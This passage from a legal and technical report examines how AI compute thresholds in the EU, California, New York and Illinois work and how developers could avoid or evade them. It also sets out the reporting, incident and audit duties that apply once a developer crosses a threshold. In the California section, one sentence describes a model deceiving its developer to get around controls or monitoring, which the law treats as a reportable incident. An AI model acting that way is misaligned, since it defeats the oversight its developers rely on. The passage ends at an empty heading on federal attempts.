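# Reporting duties, good-faith rules and whistleblower protection against evasion of AI compute thresholds

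## Compute thresholds and the ways a developer can act in bad faith

A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a law applies to an artificial intelligence (AI) model or its developer. The threshold is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train the model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP). The European Union, California and New York have all written such thresholds into law. A company above the threshold has extra duties, such as publishing its safety procedures and reporting serious incidents to an authority.

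A developer counts its own compute, so one acting in bad faith can miscount, arrange its work to stay under the threshold, or hide what it has built. Lawmakers have three tools against this. A reporting duty requires the developer to give information to an authority, either unprompted or on request. A duty of good faith makes honest dealing a legal requirement in itself, and a related anti-avoidance rule lets the authority disregard arrangements made to stay outside the law. Whistleblower protection forbids employers from punishing insiders who report what the company is hiding, and a reward programme also pays those insiders a share of the resulting penalty.

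### What the count measures, and why lawmakers chose it

A law-review article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed. Multiplying speed by time gives the total number of operations. For example, a cluster that sustains 10^19 operations per second reaches 10^25 operations in under twelve days and 10^26 in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

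The developer has to reserve chips and time in advance, so it can estimate a model's training compute before training ends, and usually before it begins. Other measures, such as the number of users or the harm a model has demonstrably done, become known only after release, as Transformer's 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out. A law that aims to catch a dangerous capability before anyone can misuse it needs a trigger that works before release.

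Compute also tracks capability, though loosely. Researchers have found scaling laws, by which a model's error on unseen data falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase together. A model's practical abilities are harder to forecast. Early models in the GPT-3 line scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, though some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The relation between compute and capability also changes over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research finding that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute about every nine months. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about a quarter of that in eighteen months. Even supporters therefore make modest claims for compute as a metric. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call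 it the most suitable metric currently available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* grants that compute is fairly easy to define and measure, but doubts that it will be a complete solution over the longer term.

A high compute threshold also exempts universities and start-ups without a written exemption, because training at that scale costs so much. According to a supporting statement reproduced in the California Legislature's analysis of the state's law, the law reaches only companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Transformer argues that measuring danger directly, as some critics prefer, would require expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that foreseeably pose no such danger, and would hurt small firms most.

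### The thresholds in late 2026

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set the first compute threshold. The EU set one ten times lower in June 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it; a lighter bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, basing it on California's and New York's, according to Dougherty (2026) in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

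Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, as Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) explain in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. The European Commission can also reach that conclusion by its own decision, so a model below the threshold may still be classified as having systemic risk. California's SB 53 has no equivalent provision. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model below that figure is not a frontier model, regardless of its capabilities. The New York State Legislature adopted the same definition. Both states add a revenue test. A "large frontier developer", which has the heavier duties,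 is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* gives the same revenue figure for Illinois, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists the start dates.

| Law | Compute line | Effect of crossing it | Status in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, hence a systemic-risk model | In law since 2024; the Commission can amend the figure by delegated act | Pistillo and Villalobos |
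| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The company becomes a frontier developer; more duties above $500 million revenue | In force since January 2026 | AGORA, The Paypers |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | As in California | Takes effect on January 1, 2027; registration open | New York State Legislature, The Paypers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models, on the California and New York pattern | Duties for developers above $500 million revenue | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | CBS News, The Paypers |
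| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | History: President Trump revoked it on taking office | *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* |

Congress has not passed a compute threshold of its own. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed in November that the bill not override stronger state laws.

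### Four stories behind one number

Suppose a developer reports that its new model took 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American line.

A developer that stays below a compute threshold may just have wanted a smaller model. Smaller models cost less to train and run, and the loss in ability can be slight. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller version of its o1 reasoning model, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. The threshold laws leave companies free to build such models for ordinary commercial reasons.

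A developer can also breach a duty without bad faith, by counting honestly and getting the total wrong. No agreed standard for measuring training compute existed when *The Role of Compute Thresholds* appeared, and ordinary training practices raise doubts about what to count. When a training run crashes and restarts from a saved checkpoint, for example, it may be unclear whether the repeated operations count twice. When a developer uses one model to write training text for another, EU rules count those operations towards the second model's total. SB 53 includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention synthetic data. A firm that leaves out 2 × 10^25 operations of text generation and arrives at 9 × 10^25 may therefore have read Californian law correctly and still have the wrong figure under EU rules.

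Avoidance is a different matter. The word means arranging work so that it formally stays outside a rule while defeating the rule's purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos give a simple pattern. A developer owns Model A, which sits below the line, and wants something more capable. To train Model B from scratch would take it over. So the developer builds Model A up through heavy fine-tuning instead, under a rule that may not count fine-tuning, as Executive Order 14110 may not have. Everything it tells the authority is true. (SB 53 closes this particular route, since fine-tuning goes into its total.)

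Evasion means breaking a duty that applies, through a false statement, an omission or concealment. For example, if the threshold is 10^26 operations, a developer evades the law when its training logs add up to 1.3 × 10^26 but it reports 9 × 10^25. A developer that files nothing and keeps the model for internal use evades the law just as much.

Bad faith covers avoidance and evasion when the developer does them knowingly. Knowledge matters because a developer trying to save money and one trying to stay below the threshold can run the same training job on the same chips. To learn the developer's reason, an authority has to examine the company's messages and records of its meetings, or talk to someone who was there.

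### Why the authority depends on the developer's word

Compute can in principle be verified after training, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds* lists among its attractions. But to verify a count, an inspector needs records of which chips worked on which job and for how long, and the developer or its cloud supplier holds those records.

Outsiders can only estimate how much compute a model used. Pistillo and Villalobos, using a public database at the end of 2024, wrote that around 20 models appeared to cross 10^25 FLOP and that no known model crossed 10^26. By mid-2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan could not establish whether OpenAI's o1 and o3 were above 10^26. They report industry guesses that post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main run) took between 10 and 20 per cent of a model's total compute. Where a model falls in that range can determine whether the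 law applies. For example, if a model's main run used 8.5 × 10^25 operations and post-training makes up 10 per cent of the total, the total is 9.4 × 10^25 and the model is exempt. At 20 per cent, the total is 1.06 × 10^26 and the law applies. An outsider who knew the exact compute of the main run would still need the company to disclose how much post-training added.

California's definition also depends on a company's intentions, which outsiders cannot observe. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts a training run for which it has used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold, so its status in the first weeks of a run depends on its plans.

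SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions by January 1, 2027 and every year after. The department must consider, among other things, how far parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. It has published these criteria with a form for outside input. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, the law is designed so that companies, which hold most of the expertise, devise their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims.

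There is not much checking yet of which companies the scheme covers. New York requires each large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it operates in the state. The statute requires the statement to include names, addresses, owners and contact persons, but not training compute, though the new state office may ask for more. A developer that has decided it is below the threshold files no statement. The state can take action against companies that fail to register, but when The Paypers reported on the registration portal in November 2026, a spokesperson had declined to explain how it would do so.

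### Would developers do it?

Some critics had warned that companies would soon be able to conceal the size of a training run by spreading it over many sites. Transformer considers such evasion unlikely, because a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and it is hard to imagine a company spending that much and also lying brazenly to a government that has a good chance of finding out. A company would also gain little by lying. In the two-stage scheme that Transformer defends, crossing the threshold leads only to testing, and restrictions follow only if the tests find something dangerous. The company would be risking its standing with the state, its investors and its own staff to avoid some tests and paperwork.

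Transformer's argument is based on incentives, not on any record of developers' conduct, and it depends heavily on the "good chance" of discovery. The fine alone would not deter anyone, because New York's is capped at $1 million for a first violation, well under one per cent of what such a model costs. The argument is also weaker against a company that does not act "brazenly" but reads an unclear counting rule in its own favour and deliberately avoids asking the regulator what it means.

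Dean Ball argues that compute is a poor measure even when companies apply it honestly. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay, he compares AI law with the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates American banks differently according to the capital they hold. Those rules distort incentives too, but banks generally want to grow, whereas compute is a cost that companies try to cut with or without a law. Ball gives the example of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses and released a model that outperformed the original GPT-4 of a year earlier with roughly one eighteenth of the parameters. If efficiency improves at anything like that rate, powerful models will end up below any fixed threshold because of ordinary cost-cutting, and a regulator who investigates them for bad faith will mostly find good engineering instead. Ball argues that raising the threshold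 to follow the frontier would not help either, since it would then cover only the few largest companies, which he believed already tested their models seriously.

Ball does not deny that the temptation exists. He and Ramakrishnan expect that companies may have an incentive to keep models just below a threshold, precisely because the counting questions have so many defensible answers. They expect regulators to respond with investigations and audits, at considerable cost and without a matching gain in safety. Their remedy is to regulate the company instead, with a trigger such as its annual spending on AI research or on compute. (Ball has since gone to work at OpenAI, as Ziosi and colleagues note.)

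Much of this fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act less well than it fitted SB 1047. Their revenue test already applies to the company. They also define a frontier developer as anyone who *has trained* a frontier model, so a company that has crossed the compute threshold once keeps that status even if its next model is smaller. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect the most powerful models of the next few years to pass any threshold lawmakers set today. The temptation to stay under it should therefore be strongest for companies that have never crossed it, and for companies already covered that want to keep a particular model out of their published reports.

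Pistillo and Villalobos worry mainly about what a developer can do without lying. They examine four techniques that save training compute or add capability in ways a threshold may miss: fine-tuning, using an existing model to teach a new one, expanding a small model into a larger one, and using more compute when the model answers a question. They estimate large savings, around tenfold for some forms of reuse. If they are right, Transformer is focusing on the wrong problem, because the prospect of discovery deters a liar but not a developer whose statements are all accurate and whose methods are in the published literature. A stricter duty to report the compute count would not help much either, because the count would be correct. They propose changing what goes into the total.

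They wrote before SB 53, whose definition includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so some of the gaps they describe are now narrower, at least in the two states whose definition counts both. They also concede that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. Their evidence is about what the techniques can do. All four have ordinary uses, so a developer that adopts one may want a cheaper or better model and not have considered the threshold at all.

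## Technical studies of what a compute count leaves out

How much room those four techniques leave for evasion depends on which compute counts toward the total. Europe and the American states calculate that total differently, and the European rules became much more precise after Pistillo and Villalobos wrote their paper.

### How the European count works

The AI Act applies its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under Recital 111, a passage in the Act's explanatory preamble, this includes computation for every activity meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training (the first large run on general data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add the general rule that a provider should count all compute that contributed or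 will contribute to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Under the rule, a developer that generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. A developer that starts from existing weights (the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned) must add the compute used to produce them. The rule excludes compute used for safety tests, for failed experiments that staff learned from, and for generating synthetic data that anyone can download. The most important exclusion here concerns distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student's total includes the compute used to generate the teacher's private outputs, but not the compute used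 to train the teacher. If training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and training the student, including generating its training text, took 8 × 10^24, the student is below the European threshold.

The figure is also imprecise, because a provider calculating it from chip speed and time has to estimate what share of their peak speed the chips achieved on average. The Commission gives the example of a model that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50 per cent utilisation the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP; at 40 per cent it would be about 5.3 × 10^23. Providers have to make a first estimate before the large run starts, so the Commission accepts one that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider may therefore report 8 × 10^24 when the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25, provided it believed its own estimate.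 A developer in bad faith could pick the low end every time, and nobody could tell from the number alone.

Further training by the provider, or on its behalf, belongs to the same model for as long as that model exists. If an unconnected company modifies the model, the Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model once the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original is a systemic-risk model. The Commission expected few modifications to be that large in 2025.

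### The American count, and what happened to distilled models

California's SB 53 also adds up compute across the stages. The vetoed SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already over 10^26 operations, and would have treated the result as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning itself took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The original text of New York's frontier AI law covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment removed the distillation clause and a separate cost test. A distilled model is therefore covered in New York only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

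The change matters less for a company that trained the teacher itself, because the teacher already makes that company a frontier developer, although its student model still falls outside the duties that attach to each frontier model. A company that distils somebody else's frontier model may now have no duties under the Act.

### Two affiliates and one model

A firm might train a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and an affiliate (a company under common ownership or control) might then train it further with another 3 × 10^25. The finished model would have taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations, 10 per cent over the American threshold, although neither company would have exceeded the threshold on its own.

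In Europe the split achieves nothing, because the base model alone is at eight times the threshold. If the affiliate works on the firm's behalf, its training counts as a later stage of the same model. If it is independent, it becomes the provider of its own systemic-risk model, because its training used 37.5 per cent of the original compute, which is above the one-third cutoff. The Commission decides case by case which description fits, and control over the weights may be an important factor. In later guidance, its AI Office also considers operational control over the resulting system, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

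Dividing every figure by ten brings the example close to the European threshold. The stages are then 8 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24, and because the compute behind the starting weights counts, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold. A narrow gap remains when an independent company does the extra training. If it adds only 2.5 × 10^24, the finished model totals 1.05 × 10^25, which is still over the threshold, but the modification is 31 per cent of the original. The company is then not a provider under the one-third test, and the original developer had no part in the extra training. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide otherwise.

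In California, the finished model is over the threshold, but it is less clear who counts as its frontier developer. SB 53's test for a frontier developer includes the compute that the person has used or intends to use. The firm can say it used 8 × 10^25, and the affiliate can say it used 3 × 10^25. The law does mention affiliates, but in its revenue test, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) shows. The state could reply that the model's total includes the original run, so whoever finished the model trained a frontier model, or that the firm intended to use the whole amount from the start. The second argument looks strong if one board planned both stages, but weak if the affiliate decided on the extra training a year later.

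The state cannot simply dismiss the narrow reading, because without it a start-up could become a frontier developer just by slightly adjusting another company's frontier model. An anti-avoidance rule would let the state treat the two affiliates as one without catching the start-up. Without such a rule, the yearly review of SB 53's definitions could settle the point. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the complexity of determining whether a person or model is covered among the factors for that review. New York has the same problem to the extent that its test for developers matches California's.

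### Four gaps and their estimated size

Pistillo and Villalobos tried to quantify how much room four techniques give developers to avoid compute thresholds. The techniques are fine-tuning, model reuse (distillation is the best-known kind), model expansion and inference compute, meaning the operations a finished model performs to answer a request.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed remedy | Rules in late 2026 |
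|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Detectable general improvement from about 15% more compute | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training | Counts in the EU, California and New York |
| Model reuse | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Cover every student of a teacher above the threshold; lower the threshold tenfold for reused models | The teacher's training does not count towards the student |
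| Model expansion | 20–76% less training compute | Lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 in the US and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or to 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 to be cautious | The EU counts compute behind the starting weights, but makes no allowance for the saving |
| Inference compute | 100 to 1,000 times more per request replaces about 100 times the training compute | Convert the excess into training compute and add it | Does not count |

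Pistillo and Villalobos did not want regulators to count every small instance of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, and at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They used a scaling law to find a figure that would separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining presented as fine-tuning.

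The law comes from DeepMind's 2022 *Chinchilla* study, and in it a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Loss varies by about 1 per cent for reasons of chance, so Pistillo and Villalobos required a fall of 2 per cent, about two standard deviations, before calling an improvement real. The loss then has to drop to 0.98 of its old value:

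(new compute / old compute)^(−0.15) = 0.98

new compute / old compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer needs 14.4 per cent more compute to get there, which they round up to 15.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the exponent. With −0.10 in place of −0.15, the same 2 per cent improvement would take about 22 per cent more compute. The calculation also finds the smallest improvement a statistician could detect, which is not the same as a new or dangerous ability. In the paper's own evidence, three families of fine-tuned models scored clearly better than their base models on some tests after fine-tuning that took under 10 per cent of the training compute. The paper also cites one method that greatly improved a model's results on practical tasks using between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the training compute. So the 15 per cent rule could miss some fine-tuning that matters,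 particularly where the gain is in one narrow field.

They write that the rule would bring models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations within the American threshold of 10^26, but this does not follow. Adding 15 per cent to 1.5 × 10^25 gives about 1.7 × 10^25, less than a fifth of the threshold. A model that gets exactly 15 per cent extra has to start at about 8.7 × 10^25 to reach the threshold, and one that starts at 1.5 × 10^25 would need fine-tuning that used more than five times the compute of its original training. They may have meant 15 per cent *of the threshold*, which is 1.5 × 10^25 and fits their remark that such fine-tuning would cost over $15 million when a full run costs about $100 million. The error matters because they use the same figure to argue that enforcement would be easy, since fewer than ten developers had models above 1.5 × 10^25. A regulator cannot tell from that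 count how many developers the rule would reach.

The rule would cover the two affiliates, since 37.5 per cent is far above 15 per cent and their combined compute is over 10^26. Under SB 53, the total is the same, but no percentage is involved.

**Model reuse.** The tenfold figure combines quite different findings. One set of distilled language models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute (2.5 times less). MiniMA, distilled from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, took 50 times less compute. Other examples measure size instead of compute. TinyBERT, for instance, is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, the early Google language model it was distilled from. A smaller model can take just as much compute to train, because the training compute of a typical language model is roughly six times its parameters times the tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. A model with a tenth of the parameters,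 trained on ten times the text, therefore takes about the same compute.

The rest of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Agents that learned from earlier agents needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match them, but only two to five times less to surpass them. A developer trying to improve on its existing model would probably see a saving closer to the lower range.

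Covering every student of a teacher above the threshold seems the better of the two remedies, because it does not depend on the saving being exactly tenfold. New York had a version of this remedy but removed it. The remedy requires the authority to know about the teacher, and Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a developer might never release the teacher. Withholding it would not help the developer under SB 53, where a developer's status depends on training, not release. It is less certain whether withholding it would help in Europe, although the European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others.

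**Model expansion.** The largest compute saving in the range, 76 per cent, comes from an image-recognition model. In the same experiment, the saving was 39 per cent for one small language model and 60 per cent for another, so a regulator who lowered a language-model threshold based on the 76 per cent figure would lower it too far. Since the paper came out, the Commission's guidelines have closed part of the gap by expressly including the compute used to produce the starting weights in the total. The total still doesn't account for the saving itself, since an expanded model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP in all may be as good as one that took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch.

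**Inference compute** is the gap that a training threshold is least able to close. A model can produce many candidate answers and choose among them, and so perform like a model with far more training. Pistillo and Villalobos report that the benefit usually levels off after a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in inference, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference can substitute for 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. Their illustration of the remedy contains another slip (it describes a rise from 10^11 to 10^15 operations as three orders of magnitude, when it is four), but this doesn't affect the principle. The amount of inference can change with every request, long after the developer has filed its count, so one model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Heavy inference also makes every answer more expensive, and Pistillo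 and Villalobos accept that this may deter developers from using it to avoid the threshold.

### Old measurements and a fixed line

Most of these estimates come from models that were small or old even in January 2025. The expansion figures rest largely on models with a few hundred million parameters or fewer, such as BERT-Base and GPT-2 Medium. The reinforcement-learning results date from 2018 and 2022 and do not concern language models. The general exchange rate between training and inference is from 2023, before OpenAI's o1 made long reasoning during inference a selling point. Savings measured on small models may shrink or grow at 10^26 operations. Until someone repeats the measurements on models of the size these laws cover, the figures are a reason to review the counting rules but a poor basis for setting a new threshold, even to one significant figure.

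General progress in algorithms may matter more than any of the four techniques, and it requires no special effort from a developer who wants to stay below the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a nine-month doubling time for algorithmic efficiency, which amounts to a sixteenfold improvement in three years. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden signed his executive order, would take about 6 × 10^24 in October 2026, which is below even the European threshold. This estimate extends an average drawn from earlier models, and any given capability may not follow it. Even at half that pace, however, the figure would be 2.5 × 10^25, well below the American threshold.

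A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 also covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have included efficient models that reached that performance with less compute. The final bill replaced the clause with tests of compute and cost, which are easier to apply but likely to become outdated sooner. Some later proposals would instead require developers to report efficiency gains.

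In Europe, by contrast, France and Germany have pushed to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were about to cross it, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

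Both pressures make sense because the laws have different aims. The AI Act targets capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. The European Commission reads that as a level that rises over time, so a rising threshold suits the Act. SB 53 targets catastrophic risk, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, and that risk does not shrink because better models exist elsewhere. With each year of progress, more of the models SB 53 was meant to cover therefore fall below its fixed threshold, and raising the threshold would exclude even more of them.

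These measurements indicate how much room developers have to avoid the thresholds, but they cannot show whether anyone has used it. A cluster of reported totals just below 10^25 or 10^26 would suggest avoidance, but Pistillo and Villalobos note that many models have no public compute estimate, and a 30 per cent margin of error would blur any cluster. The European evidence weighs mildly against widespread avoidance, since tens of models are expected to cross the threshold in 2026 and their developers would already have known what crossing it entailed. There is no comparable evidence for the American threshold from 2024, when no known model had reached it and staying below it was normal.

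## What the reporting laws require

An authority that cannot work out a company's compute from outside depends on what the law requires the company to disclose. Europe requires a developer over the threshold to prove how much compute it used. The statutes in California, New York and Illinois do not require this proof, but they do require safety documents and incident reports, and only from companies over the threshold.

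### The European notice

A provider must notify the European Commission when its model meets the AI Act's condition for high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model meets this condition above 10^25 FLOP. The provider has two weeks from the day the model meets the condition or the day "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online edition of the Act that includes the amendments of July 2026. The law firm Hannes Snellman says these rules took effect on 2 August 2025.

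If a board approves a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 March and training starts in May, the notice is due by 15 March, before the model exists. If a company plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and decides in July to extend it to 1.2 × 10^25, it has two weeks from that decision to file. The article does not specify whose knowledge counts, so a company could argue that the engineers who saw the total rising had not told anyone responsible for filing.

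The notice must contain the information needed to demonstrate that the model meets the condition, which will usually mean the compute count and an explanation of how the provider calculated it. The provider may also argue that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It must substantiate this argument, and if the argument fails, the model counts as a systemic-risk model. A developer that finds the threshold too crude for its model therefore has a lawful way to contest it, which makes a misleadingly low compute count harder to excuse.

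Once a model has systemic-risk status, Article 55 adds continuing duties. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and secure it against theft. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), the tests must take place before the model first goes on the market and must include adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. The provider may run the tests itself or hire outsiders.

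Article 55 also requires the provider to report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Under the Act, serious incidents include a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report "without undue delay", but the article doesn't specify a number of days.

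The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that providers can follow to show compliance, sets fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A signatory files its first report within two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signatories also give the AI Office their safety framework, and a report on each systemic-risk model by the time they put it on the market. A provider that doesn't sign the Code must still meet every duty in Article 55, but without fixed deadlines.

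The Commission can also act on its own initiative. Under Article 91, it can request documents and any further information it needs to assess a provider's compliance. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model directly, with access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaching the Act, refusing access, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request. The Act as originally adopted gave the Commission this power to fine from 2 August 2026.

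### California

Most of the documents SB 53 requires are due at release. In AGORA's copy of the text, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller company's report need only give a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, and its intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It must separately publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk.

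"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a model that a company keeps for its own use does not trigger a transparency report. To cover such models, a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the company writes to the office to specify another reasonable schedule. The public does not see them. The California Legislature's list of late changes to the bill includes removing the internal-use assessments from public disclosure and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

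All frontier developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office's reporting form covers the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

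The definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident in which the model materially contributed to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. It covers loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights, only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The only event that counts without causing harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

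In California, the theft of a frontier model's weights is therefore not a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt. The European Code would normally require a report of the same theft within five days. The American definition also gives a developer acting in bad faith some room to avoid reporting its model's deception, because the developer is the first to decide whether the model's behaviour "materially" increased the risk.

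### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of an incident but shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours and changed when it starts. California's deadline runs from discovery of the incident, so a developer there can try to delay it by leaving its own inquiry unfinished. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses only the reasonable-belief test. Leaving an inquiry unfinished should therefore not delay the deadline in either state once staff have learned enough, whatever the company has formally concluded. Both states keep the 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

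New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's go to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both states require large developers to submit quarterly summaries on internal use. Unlike California, they let a company change the schedule only if the agency agrees.

Illinois requires the same disclosure statement from large developers as New York, but requires them to renew it every year instead of every two. Operating without a statement, or leaving false information in it uncorrected, carries a penalty of $1,000 a day. The other penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

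The Illinois law takes effect in two stages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the start date for the disclosure statement and staff protections, and January 1, 2028 for the safety framework and audits. The section on incident reports has no later date, so it should take effect with the Act in 2027.

Illinois is the first state to mandate audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York's final law omits audits that earlier drafts contained. California also considered requiring them. A California State Assembly analysis describes a version of SB 53 with annual audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

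Each large frontier developer in Illinois must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, from 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no copies.

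The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe and explain material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials who ask for access to the report are entitled only to a version with redactions, for example to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. Outside the company, only the auditor, whom the company chose and pays, has seen everything.

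The audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Incident reports are in a different section, so the audit covers them only indirectly, through the part of the framework on identifying and responding to incidents. The Act does not require the auditor to recalculate training compute.

### The federal attempts

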